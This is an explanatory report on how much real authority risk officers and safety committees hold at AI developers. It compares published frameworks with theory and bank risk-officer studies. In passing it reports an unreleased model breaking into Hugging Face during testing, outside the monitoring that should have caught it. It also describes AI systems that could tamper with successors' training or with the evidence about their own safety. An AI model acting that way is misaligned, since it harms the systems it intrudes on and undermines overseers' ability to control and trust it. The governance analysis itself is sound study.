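# Risk officers and safety committees in AI labs: what authority they hold on paper and in practice

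## The posts, the committees and the decisions they bear on

Risk officers and safety committees judge whether an AI company's models are safe enough to train further, use or release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have several. Their titles sound alike, but their powers differ greatly, even within one company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders, reviews the test results for each major model and recommends what to do. The chief executive can decide without it, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", or hold up a decision by prolonging its review. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. It can require stronger safeguards and even halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows the company's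 restructuring.

An outsider who hears that "a safety committee reviewed the model" learns very little without knowing which committee it was and what would have happened if it had objected.

### Frameworks and thresholds

Most of the written rules are in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Frontier models are the most capable of their time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains that these policies also set conditions for halting development or deployment when the safeguards fall short. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

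Both policies began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers then borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act among the laws with roots in these policies. OpenAI now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, and uses its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

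A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. It counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working exploits for them with no human involved. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI first classified a model as Critical in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the cybersecurity threshold.

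Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes human judgment. At OpenAI, staff compile the results of automated tests into a report, and the SAG then makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment". In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but it conceded in the same update that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Whoever decides has considerable power over what follows, because the stronger safeguards remain optional if they find that the model has not crossed the threshold.

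### Four decisions

A developer first has to decide whether to continue training a model. This decision drew little public attention until the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI then paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) and put its largest training run on hold. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier run of this kind should continue without structured safety documentation.

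Developers also make decisions about internal deployment, the use of a model by their own staff and systems before or without public release. A model can do damage at this stage even if no customer ever uses it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how AI systems in heavy use inside AI companies could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Outsiders see little of these decisions. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed, and by then the model is already in use. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that only its staff use, provided they mark a substantial advance in capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November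 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards.

Release decisions are the best documented, since developers usually publish test results alongside a new model. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the "go/no-go" decision.

A safety officer's authority also depends on who sets the rules. An officer with full power to enforce a threshold can still lose a dispute if someone else can change the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework just as it was concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The version then in force called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any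 model reached that level, but the company was still revising the rule in the same few weeks that it was applying it.

Anthropic has also changed its rules quickly, putting five versions of its RSP into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The February version dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. But an April version strengthened outside scrutiny by giving the company's trustees the right to request an external review.

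### The posts and committees

The posts take a few legal forms, which affect how independent a holder can be. A post may belong to one person, a management group or a board committee. A management group consists of executives or other staff, whom the chief executive can ordinarily replace. A board committee consists of some of the directors, and directors ordinarily hire and fire the chief executive. A post's reporting line shows who appoints, directs, pays and can remove its holder.

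The central post at Anthropic is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member who is responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and who approves certain development and deployment decisions. The board of directors sits above the company's management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees separate from both management and the board, elects a majority of the board.

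OpenAI's Head of Preparedness is the manager responsible for assessing severe risks from the company's models. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a management group, and the company's leadership picks its members and chair. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board.

Google DeepMind relies more on councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, a management group, reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Its chairs are the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and a vice president, Helen King, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The AGI Safety Council is an advisory group under Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. Google DeepMind (2025) described the council's job as analysing risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental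 tasks, and recommending safety measures. Google (2026) assigns the approval of model releases to an internal Launch Review forum rather than to either council. It also mentions an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

### A ladder of decision rights

"Oversight" can mean almost anything, from receiving a copy of a memo to stopping a launch. It helps to separate the rights that the word covers. From the weakest upward, with the last one standing somewhat apart:

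1. To be informed. Anthropic's chief executive and RSO send each Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from the company's models, to the board and the LTBT after approving it.
2. To advise. OpenAI's SAG recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership may reject the recommendation.
3. To approve jointly. Anthropic's chief executive and RSO together give final approval to a Risk Report and to the development or deployment plans that depend on it.
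4. To block. Under OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026, each senior leader who reviews the safety case for a training run can veto the run.
5. To reverse afterwards. OpenAI's board can overturn a decision that the company's leadership has already made.

The right to reverse a decision ranks highest because it overrides everyone else's, but in practice it may be worth less than the right to block. A director has to learn of the decision in time, and some decisions are hard to reverse. For example, a company can switch off a service but cannot undo an intrusion that its model committed during a test.

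A body's place on the ladder also depends on the decision. Anthropic ordinarily just notifies the LTBT of a Risk Report. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk (the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers other developers have already created), both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the report. This moves the LTBT from the first rung to the third.

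### Three questions to ask of any post

OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. A member who opposes a launch may therefore be opposing the people who will later decide whether that member stays. This is a reason to look at the reporting line before the job description, though it doesn't prove that anyone has held back. Anthropic's policy calls the RSO "a designated member of staff", but its governance section does not specify who designates that person.

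An officer who has only a right to advise cannot block a decision they disagree with. Joint approval seems much stronger because, on a natural reading, either party can refuse, but Anthropic's approval procedure has no step for handling a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs address disagreement more directly. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a second team member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom has a veto.

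The SAG's delay does not stop a release, because the ban on filibusters lets OpenAI's leadership go ahead while the group is still deliberating. OpenAI chose the opposite default for training runs. Its published guidelines describe a rule under which a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert within a set time. An automatic pause can protect against a reviewer who is too busy or timid to act, which a veto cannot do because someone has to use it. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them.

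### Formal authority, real authority and the available evidence

Formal authority is the right to make or block a decision, as written in a policy, contract or charter. Real authority is actual control over the decision, regardless of who holds the formal right.

Economists have modelled the gap between authority on paper and authority in practice, and either can exceed the other. An advisory group with no formal powers has real authority if the chief executive accepts all its recommendations because nobody else understands the tests. An officer with a veto who hears of problems only after the launch has very little real authority.

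Written rules are the easiest evidence to get, but they show only what authority exists on paper. Records of who held each post give some evidence of authority in practice, though even basic facts can be disputed. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Sworn testimony about release decisions is more informative. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. *Not For Private Gain* counts this as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. The testimony is better evidence than a charter because it concerns a power the committee has used.

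Incidents can expose gaps that no document would show. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. That monitoring therefore produced no alert for a committee to act on. Outside assessors may later provide another kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. They will mainly study the technology, so they may learn less about who overruled whom.

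Most of the deliberation stays private. OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its staff. The public gets edited versions, usually after the decision, which seldom record objections that someone raised and then dropped. A long run of approvals with no visible dispute could therefore mean either that the officer agreed every time or that the officer had stopped objecting.

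## What theory and studies of bank risk officers lead one to expect

Aghion and Tirole (1997) argue in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that the person with the right to decide will usually follow someone who knows more, as long as the two don't want very different things. This account of who really decides inside a company fits risk officers well.

### How an adviser can end up deciding

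In the model, a superior holds the formal authority and a subordinate investigates and advises. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first all the projects look alike to both of them, although for each of them at least one would be very bad. Both then put effort into finding out how good the projects are. The superior learns this for every project with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each otherwise learns nothing.

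A superior who knows the projects' payoffs picks their own favourite, whatever the subordinate advises. If only the subordinate knows them, the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal, which may not be the superior's favourite but is better than choosing blindly and risking a disastrous one. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping and say the subordinate then has real authority. If neither knows the payoffs, they do nothing.

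Suppose a chief executive has the final say on releases and knows how risky a model is with probability 0.2, while the risk officer knows with probability 0.7. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two find out independently. The executive's own judgment settles 20% of cases. Although the officer can only advise, the officer's view prevails in more than half of cases, because the officer knows and the executive doesn't in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of them. In the other 24%, neither knows.

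The executive's expected payoff depends on how far they and the officer agree. Let B be the executive's payoff from their favourite project, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of B that they can expect when the officer chooses. The executive's expected payoff is then EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of finding things out. In the example, that comes to about 0.70B if α is 0.9 and 0.37B if α is 0.3. The executive rubber-stamps the officer's choice in both cases, because even a poor match is better than nothing. The executive's gain from knowing more themselves is proportional to 1 − αe, which rises from 0.37 to 0.79 as agreement falls. So a chief executive who thinks the risk officer is too cautious has about twice as much reason to look for a second opinion as one who mostly agrees with the officer.

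If the executive builds a rival source of information, such as another evaluation team, E might rise to 0.6. The officer's share then drops to 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, half of what it was, even though the company's written policy hasn't changed. In the model the officer also works less hard, because the work is less likely to affect the outcome. If the officer's effort falls in proportion to the chance of being heard, e drops to 0.35 and the officer prevails in only 14% of cases. Nobody knows the answer in 0.4 × 0.65 = 26% of cases, slightly more than before, even though the company has paid for a second source. The drop in effort is the weaker part of this argument for safety staff, since someone who fears a catastrophe may keep working even when ignored.

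The model's default is inaction, but in a company where releases go ahead unless somebody shows a reason to stop, the 24% of cases in which nobody knows become releases that nobody understood. OpenAI's rule against filibusters leans toward going ahead, while its automatic pause for training runs leans toward stopping. The default matters more when knowledge is scarcer. If the executive knows with probability 0.1 and the officer with probability 0.3, nobody knows in 63% of cases, and the default determines more decisions than the two of them together.

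An uninformed superior still has some power, though. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that if one of the plausible projects would harm the superior, and the subordinate can produce evidence that the superior can check, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful project. Requiring a safety case works on the same principle. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the model as well as its builders do, but does need evidence that someone outside the project can verify. Refusing approval achieves much less if the builders can offer only their opinion.

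The same arithmetic limits the authority of officers and committees that do hold a veto, because they are now the superior and the team that built and tested the model is the well-informed subordinate. If a board committee knows the answer with probability 0.1 and the team with probability 0.9, the team's view prevails in 81% of cases. Overload and urgency both raise that figure. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who get involved only when the documents reach them usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

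A veto can also reduce the information a committee receives, because a team that expects the committee to want something different gains by withholding what it knows. In the model, a subordinate volunteers early information only if the share of their best outcome they expect from a well-informed superior exceeds their own chance of knowing the answer. A team with a 90% chance of knowing the answer would share early information only if it expected a well-informed committee to give it more than 90% of what it wants.

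### The post as decoration

Sociologists have a less flattering account of why such posts exist. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt offices, plans and procedures because the outside world expects them, then keep them separate from daily work so that they don't interfere with it, which they called decoupling. Lauren Edelman (1992) applied a similar idea to American civil rights law, which was vague about what employers had to do. Many employers created special offices and written rules as visible signs of compliance, but these did not necessarily change their practices. An AI developer that wants to reassure regulators, customers and recruits has much the same motive for creating such posts.

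On this account, knowing more does not help the officer, because the company files the advice and launches anyway. If Aghion and Tirole are right, appointing an expert changes the company's decisions even if the expert has no formal powers, whereas if the post is decoupled, the company makes the same decisions as before.

Some evidence from finance supports the sociologists. Hines and Peters studied financial institutions that voluntarily formed risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the step was largely symbolic, as cited in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019).

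However, a risk officer hired for show may still try to expand the role. According to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by the sociologist Frank Dobbin, earlier researchers had found that compliance professionals tend to overdo compliance and expand their own roles by exaggerating how likely the government is to punish the firm.

### Why a year without a veto proves little

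Counting vetoes is not a reliable way to measure a risk officer's power. As the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz explained in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), people also exercise power by keeping matters from ever coming up for a decision. A strong officer may have no vetoes on record because teams that expect a refusal fix the model or drop the plan first. A weak officer may have none because objecting would hurt the officer and change nothing. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they warn that the count needs correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to lose.

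Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence is. Say an outsider thinks a post is equally likely to be powerful or decorative. A powerful officer visibly blocks something in one year out of five, since most teams comply beforehand, and a decorative one does so in one year out of twenty. The probability of a quiet year is then 0.80 for the powerful officer and 0.95 for the decorative one. After one quiet year, the probability that the post is powerful is

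0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

After one quiet year, the outsider's estimate of the probability that the officer is powerful falls only from 50% to 46%. Five quiet years in a row would lower it to about 30%, if each year is independent of the others. But if teams anticipate a powerful officer's decisions so well that visible blocks are as rare as under a weak officer, once in twenty years, then quiet years provide no information about which kind of officer the lab has.

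A single visible veto raises an outsider's estimate of the probability that a risk officer has real authority from 50% to 80%. The delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is known to have requested therefore deserve more attention than a long run of smooth launches. But a company that cares about appearances might stage a minor veto now and then. If officers without real authority block something in three years out of twenty, one veto raises the probability only to 57%.

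The subject of the dispute also matters. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for leaving minor matters alone and overrule subordinates only when the stakes are high for the superior. A risk officer could therefore win many disputes about documentation and still have no say over a launch that the company's revenue depends on.

### What happened at banks

Banks have the longest record of a comparable post, the chief risk officer (CRO), who oversees risk across the whole bank. The financial crisis of 2007–08 tested many CROs at once.

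The most encouraging results come from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), which studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (firms that own banks) that together held 78% of the banking system's assets. The paper scored each company every year on an index of six measures. Four concerned the CRO: whether the company had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether that committee met more often than average.

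Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the year's worst 5% of trading days. The average bank lost 4.7% on such days. Banks with an index one standard deviation higher had modestly lower tail risk the following year, by 5.4% to 13.2% depending on the statistical method, which for the average bank would mean a loss of 4.4% to 4.1% instead of 4.7%. In the crisis years the figure was 10.64%.

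Cautious banks may simply choose both low risk and strong risk officers. To address this possibility, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. They also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management after the Russian crisis of 1998, which should have little to do with the bank's own appetite for risk. A higher index was still associated with lower tail risk, and they concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain all of the association.

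Their index is less useful for identifying what makes a risk officer strong. When they replaced it with separate measures of the CRO's relative pay and the quality of board oversight, neither was significantly linked to tail risk in comparisons of each bank with itself over time. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with better board oversight.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom banks' chief risk officers (CROs) reported to. Their full sample had 372 US banks, but they had details of the reporting line for only 85, mostly larger ones. Shares in those 85 banks lost an average of 26% from July 2007 to December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, returns over that period were 24 percentage points higher at banks whose CRO reported to the board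 than at other banks, and 28 points lower at banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive.

These effects are large, but they rest on very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a CRO who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could produce much of the gap. Aebi and colleagues also say they had no valid way to rule out a hidden difference between the banks as the real cause. The result is in the expected direction, but one can't assume the 24 points would hold in another industry.

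They found no significant benefit from having the CRO on the executive board. In their main estimate, having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, while each meeting it held per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a committee was associated with higher returns overall only if it met more than six times a year, and the average committee met about four times.

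Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) that later proved dangerous. The study covered the 157 largest US banks, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a summary of the research by the software vendor Ncontracts. Balasubramanyan and colleagues give the period as 1995 to 2010.

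Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the new CROs wanted to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit for a given amount of risk, rather than minimise risk. They saw a bank well inside its limits as wasting capacity. The American Sociological Association quotes Pernell as saying that CROs saw derivatives as tools for bringing risk "up to the edge of allowable limits". The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel free to be less careful afterwards. According to the University of Toronto, Pernell suggests that other managers took the existence of a senior risk post to mean that somebody else was dealing with risk, so they policed themselves less.

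### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Pernell and colleagues looked at what happened when banks created the CRO post, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the CRO had. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, the share of banks with a CRO rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. But even in 2009, fewer than half had a CRO among their five best-paid executives.

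Balasubramanyan and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether having a CRO affects risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. The researchers could therefore compare banks that had to create these roles with banks that already had them, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Across 94 banks between 2005 and 2015, they found no significant effect of either role on risk, and only weak evidence that a CRO increased it. Banks became less risky after the law passed, but the new roles don't seem to have been the reason. The researchers see their result as compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because strong risk management may reduce risk even if requiring banks to have a CRO does not.

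The studies also measure different outcomes. A bank can hold more derivatives and still have smaller losses on its bad days, particularly if some of the derivatives are hedges. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 draft reported that banks with stronger risk management traded fewer derivatives during the crisis, which would directly contradict Pernell and colleagues. In the 2012 version, which adjusts more fully for bank size, that link is no longer significant.

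Risk officers also differ in what they are trying to do. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of how CROs understood their jobs, describes some who wanted to be an influential expert voice in major decisions and others who wanted to build risk into the way the bank measured performance. Either kind could be powerful without being cautious. The most useful lesson of the derivatives study for AI developers is that officers with real authority use it to pursue their own aims, whatever those are. A head of safety who sees the job as helping launches go smoothly could have a great deal of authority and use it for that purpose.

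### How far this carries over to AI labs

The numerical findings from studies of banks don't carry over very far to AI labs. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they differ in so many ways that no statistical method could isolate the effect of a reporting line. Banks also have supervisors who examine their books, and rules on how much capital they must hold against losses. A bank's chief risk officer can appeal to those rules in an argument with the chief executive, while an AI safety officer often has only the company's own framework, which the company can rewrite.

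The outcomes are harder still to compare. The bank studies measure tail risk using daily share prices, which reflect losses to the bank's own shareholders. Nobody has a comparable daily measure of how close an AI model came to helping someone build a weapon, and most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. The banks also went through a common crisis that showed which of them were weak. AI labs have had no such test, so a lab that took large risks and got lucky looks the same as one that was careful.

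The theory probably applies to AI labs better than the estimates do, but it needs one large adjustment. Aghion and Tirole assume that anyone who investigates successfully learns the payoffs perfectly. No test of a frontier model gives such complete knowledge, so cases in which nobody knows the payoffs must be much more common in an AI lab than in their examples. The default and the burden of proof therefore matter more than the officer's rank.

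### Signs of a powerful post

An outsider can look for several things, listed here roughly in order of how much each would prove.

- The company gave up something it wanted because the officer or committee objected. It might have delayed a major launch, withheld a feature or paid for safeguards it had not planned. The cost is what makes this hard to fake.
- Plans change before the formal review. Earlier drafts, internal test reports or staff testimony might show teams reworking a model because they expected a refusal. This is the best evidence of an officer whom people obey in advance, and the only kind that can rescue a record with no vetoes in it.
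- The release waits if the officer has not finished. Where it goes ahead anyway, the officer has to win an argument against the clock.
- The officer has their own testers, budget and access to the model, and gets them before the company has fixed a launch date. An officer who reads only the product team's summary will mostly end up rubber-stamping it.
- People who object keep their jobs. If objectors tend to leave soon afterwards, or if launches continue at the same pace while the post stands empty, the post was probably not deciding much.
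- Other staff seek the officer out. Aghion and Tirole suggest finding out who "gets courted" in an organisation, since people don't waste effort on someone who cannot affect the result. Outsiders will rarely see this except through interviews or court testimony.
- The officer reports to the board, and the board can hear from them without the chief executive in the room. The bank evidence for this is thin, and it helps only if the directors themselves want caution. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and in some of their estimates did worse.
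- Rank, pay and frequent meetings count for a little. A title on its own counts for almost nothing.

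## The written rules at Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the most important risk decisions with the chief executive. The officer's clearest power to act alone is interpreting the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, lists six duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer also oversees implementation (including whether the work has enough resources), handles reports of breaches, and makes judgment calls about what the policy means.

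Under the procedure for Risk Reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide on approval jointly, although that list of duties appears to give the officer alone a veto.

### Who decides what

Under version 3.4, the rights divide as follows.

| Matter | RSO | Chief executive | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | Approves jointly | Approves jointly | Hears afterwards | Hears afterwards |
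| Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Approves jointly | Approves jointly | Must also approve | Must also approve |
| Doubtful points in the policy | Decides | No stated role | No stated role | No stated role |
| Major contracts | Reviews | No stated role | No stated role | No stated role |
| Changes to the policy | Proposes jointly | Proposes jointly | Approves | Advises |
| External review of a Risk Report | No stated right to demand one | No stated right to demand one | Advises on the choice of reviewers | Can demand one and approves the reviewers |
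| Reports of breaches | Receives and handles them | No stated role | Gets quarterly updates | No stated role |

The Responsible Scaling Officer's power to interpret the policy may matter more than it first appears. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can block a Risk Report only when marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role is major, and the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. If the officer and the chief executive conclude that a model is safe enough in absolute terms, and mention competitors only as a supporting point, the trust's veto does not apply.

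Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model, so it can launch several models between reports. The officer still has to approve relevant decisions during that time, but the policy doesn't say how. If staff start using a significantly riskier internal model between reports, Anthropic's analysis of the risks is due within 30 days, but its account of how it made the decision, and whether the decision still looks reasonable, can wait for the next report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on a review process that comes before internal deployment. This procedure sits outside the policy, so changing it apparently doesn't require the board vote that a change to the policy would.

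Anthropic must arrange an external review of a Risk Report if the trust requests one. Without a request, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide alone that the public version leaves out too much. Whether a model is highly capable depends on the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July. In July it specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. That definition may be sensible, but it also makes a compulsory review less likely unless the trust requests one.

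### What has changed since 2023

Successive versions of the policy have given the most to the trust and have removed the board's most specific power. Under version 1.0, the board approved the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic dropped this in version 2.0, in October 2024, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep up. It instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, which the chief executive and the RSO would judge.

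Version 2.0 also expanded the RSO's duties. Under version 1.0 the officer mainly made sure the company carried out its commitments and reported to the board and the trust every quarter, including on any deficiencies. Version 2.0 added approving training and deployment decisions, reviewing contracts and interpreting the policy. It described the officer as responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, primarily by making sure the policy was well designed and well implemented. Since version 3.0 the officer has been responsible only for implementing the policy. An officer who thought a model was dangerous even though it complied with the policy would have had a better claim to intervene under version 2.0.

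The board also gets notice later than it used to. Under version 2.0, if the chief executive and the RSO decided to proceed, they had to share the decision with the board and the trust before moving forward. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has them share it "promptly" after approval. The earlier notice gave a worried director some time to object before the launch, though not the power to veto it.

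Some changes since February are easy to miss. Version 3.0 promised that "separate internal reviewers" would criticise each Risk Report, whereas version 3.4 promises only to solicit internal feedback. The changelog for April mentions a change in how the company uses this feedback and describes that month's edits as mostly clarifications. Until July, Anthropic shared unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 people, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Other staff still get a lightly redacted version, but the policy relies on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer employees may now be able to do so.

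The trust's role grew in April 2026. Version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult the trustees about external reviewers. Version 3.2 gave them the right to approve the choice of reviewers, request a review and receive regular briefings. But a review would not delay a launch. Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their views could arrive about five weeks after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the plans. Anthropic has said it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and the trust consider a report.

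### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They must be able to choose who receives the report, and the options must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The company then investigates, corrects any breach it confirms and records its findings. Every quarter it updates the board on all the reports, including those it found unsubstantiated, so directors could notice a pattern that the investigators had dismissed. It must tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

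Under version 2.0, the RSO had to notify the board promptly of a serious breach. That duty now falls to the company as a whole, which makes it harder to say who would be at fault if the board were never told.

If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, but the policy has no matching rule for the chief executive. A report about the chief executive could go to the RSO, who shares the power of final approval with the chief executive, or to another executive, who probably works for the chief executive. An employee who thinks the chief executive bypassed the RSO is therefore not guaranteed access to a director, while one who thinks the two broke the rules together is, because that complaint also concerns the RSO. Staff may have other routes under Anthropic's separate, more detailed policy on reporting and retaliation, which the company updated in February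 2026 to add reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach.

The channel also covers only breaches of the policy. The chief executive and the RSO comply if they follow every step, even if they approve a model that a researcher considers reckless. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year checks only whether the company followed procedure, not whether its decisions were good. A researcher who disagrees with a decision itself can give feedback on the draft report or go public. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of the company) to stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

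Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls in 2024, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. One set of tests had finished three days late, the company had replaced some specified tasks without updating the policy, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area had not been designed to show the required safety margin. Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps systematically. For the other three shortfalls, it changed or clarified the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued, plausibly, that the tight schedule had led to rushed work, but the people who had missed the deadline were also able to propose extending it.

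### An officer with a second job

The RSO has been a co-founder who also had a large technical job. Sam McCandlish was chief technology officer while he held the post, and Jared Kaplan was chief science officer.

The best argument for this arrangement is that someone who leads research sees an AI model's abilities months before a compliance department would. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser has influence by knowing things the superior does not. Colleagues are also unlikely to ignore a co-founder, and the chief executive would find it awkward to dismiss one. The share structure that Anthropic designed for its public offering gives the co-founders a more formal source of independence, because it puts most of the shareholder vote under their joint control.

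The argument against having a research leader as the officer is that they check their own work. Someone who wants a model to succeed has to decide whether it is too dangerous to use. The officer must also see that safety work has enough resources, which means competing with their own research teams for staff and computing power. When a schedule slips, they are under pressure in both roles.

A second signature helps only to the extent that the two signers make different mistakes. Suppose the chief executive and the RSO would each wrongly approve a dangerous model one time in five (an invented figure). If their mistakes are independent, both approve it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both approve it in 20% of cases, and the second signature adds nothing. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both approve it in 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12% of cases,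 which halves the benefit of the second signature. Two people who founded a company together, read the same internal reports and share a theory of why the company should exist probably have highly correlated judgment.

They also share a financial interest. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. That is roughly 1.4% of the company, based on the article's other figures, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic applies a much stricter standard to the outsiders who review its Risk Reports, one that a co-founder serving as RSO would not meet. Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

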